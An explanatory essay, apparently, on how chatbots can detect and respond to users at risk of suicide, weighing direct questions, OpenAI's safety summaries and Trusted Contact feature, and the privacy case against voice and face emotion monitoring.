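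In early trials, participants often kept a neutral face while they read or typed, and the most useful expressions came around when they finished a message. The expression-recognition software's reported accuracy of 88 to 89 percent comes from laboratory collections of facial expressions. This figure measures how well the software labels expressions, which often don't match people's feelings.

Stacchio and colleagues also describe an experiment by Arjmand's team in which a robot interviewed 18 people about past pain. Participants found the robot more empathetic and trustworthy when it responded to their words and expressions than when it gave only neutral acknowledgements. A robot that responded warmly to the words alone might have done just as well.

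### What to do in a doubtful case

Asking is the most direct way to resolve doubt. Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 flagged users in the example whether they are thinking about suicide, and 70 percent of those at risk say yes, along with 2 percent of the others. Then 945 users at risk and 200 others say yes, so 83 percent of those who say yes are at risk. Even if 10 percent of the others said yes, nearly half of those who said yes would be at risk. These percentages are also invented, but they show that a good question can be much more informative than a cue that only doubles the odds.

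A "no" is less informative. In the first version of the example, about 4 percent of the people who say no are at risk, more than 25 times the rate among all users. The chatbot should therefore keep checking for signs of risk, though it needn't keep asking the question.

Health services ask patients what worries them because patients often don't volunteer it. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 visits to British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. The Joint Commission, which accredits American healthcare organisations, requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or over for suicidal thoughts. Screening every chatbot user would annoy many people who came for help with something unrelated, so it makes more sense for a chatbot to ask after a conversation has been flagged.

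Current tests are poorly suited to measuring how well a model can judge a user's wellbeing by asking about it. In Peart and colleagues' conversations, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so a model that asked how the user was feeling got a reply about the everyday task. Such a question also counted as a weak response in the grading, although a good answer could have made clear how the user was feeling.

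Reminding a model of earlier messages helps when they contain evidence it has lost track of. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI reports that, on difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. Without the starting scores, readers can't tell how many cases the model still gets wrong.

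OpenAI also rated the summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could carry over into a user's later chats, which is a good reason to delete summaries quickly. In ordinary conversations, users had no clear preference between responses with and without the summaries.

A human can visit the user, for example, which a model can't. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. If the automatic system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete each review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check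 in with the user. The message includes no part of the conversation.

The reviewers still depend on what the user wrote, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about responses. But the friend can phone or visit, and so hear or see the user without OpenAI recording anyone's voice or face. A friend also knows how the user normally sounds.

Professionals can miss suicide risk even when they meet someone in person. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk. This shows that many suicides follow a reassuring assessment by a professional. It doesn't measure how accurate the staff were, because it leaves out everyone who was assessed and survived, and some people's risk may have risen after the assessment.

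Adding voice or video is the least promising of these remedies for now. It could help a system decide when to ask a question, particularly when a user says "I'm fine" while crying. But a strained voice or a sad face alone is too weak a reason to alert someone or end a conversation.

### The case against emotional surveillance

In the example, 998,500 of a million users aren't at risk, but a system that looks for distress in voices or faces has to monitor them too. It will often be wrong about what users feel, and they can't easily control or check what it infers from a shaky voice or a frown. A company could also use this information to keep people talking or to sell them things. The EU bans most emotion recognition from voices and faces at work and in education.

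Monitoring may even make distress harder to find, since people tend to admit more when they believe nobody is judging them. If voice analysis made at-risk users less open, a chatbot could lose more information about their distress than it gained from their voices.

The main reply is that ignoring distress also harms people. Partnership on AI (2026) points out that millions of people, many of them undiagnosed or never in treatment, rely on chatbots as a main or only source of mental health support. Peart and colleagues report a poll for the charity Mental Health UK in which 20 percent of people who used chatbots for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 9 percent said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. A company that offers such a service would struggle to justify ignoring what its users tell it.

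This reply is strong for words that users have chosen to send, since the model has to read them anyway. It is much weaker for recording faces or analysing voices, which is more intrusive and has so far brought little benefit. Peart and colleagues suggest an optional mode that tells users what it will store, then looks for signs of distress across their conversations. A developer could offer voice analysis on the same terms.

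People who want to hide their distress would probably leave voice or face monitoring off. That is the best argument for making it compulsory, but there is no good evidence that people's voices or faces reveal distress they are trying to hide. Until there is, compulsory monitoring would reduce every user's privacy without a demonstrated benefit.
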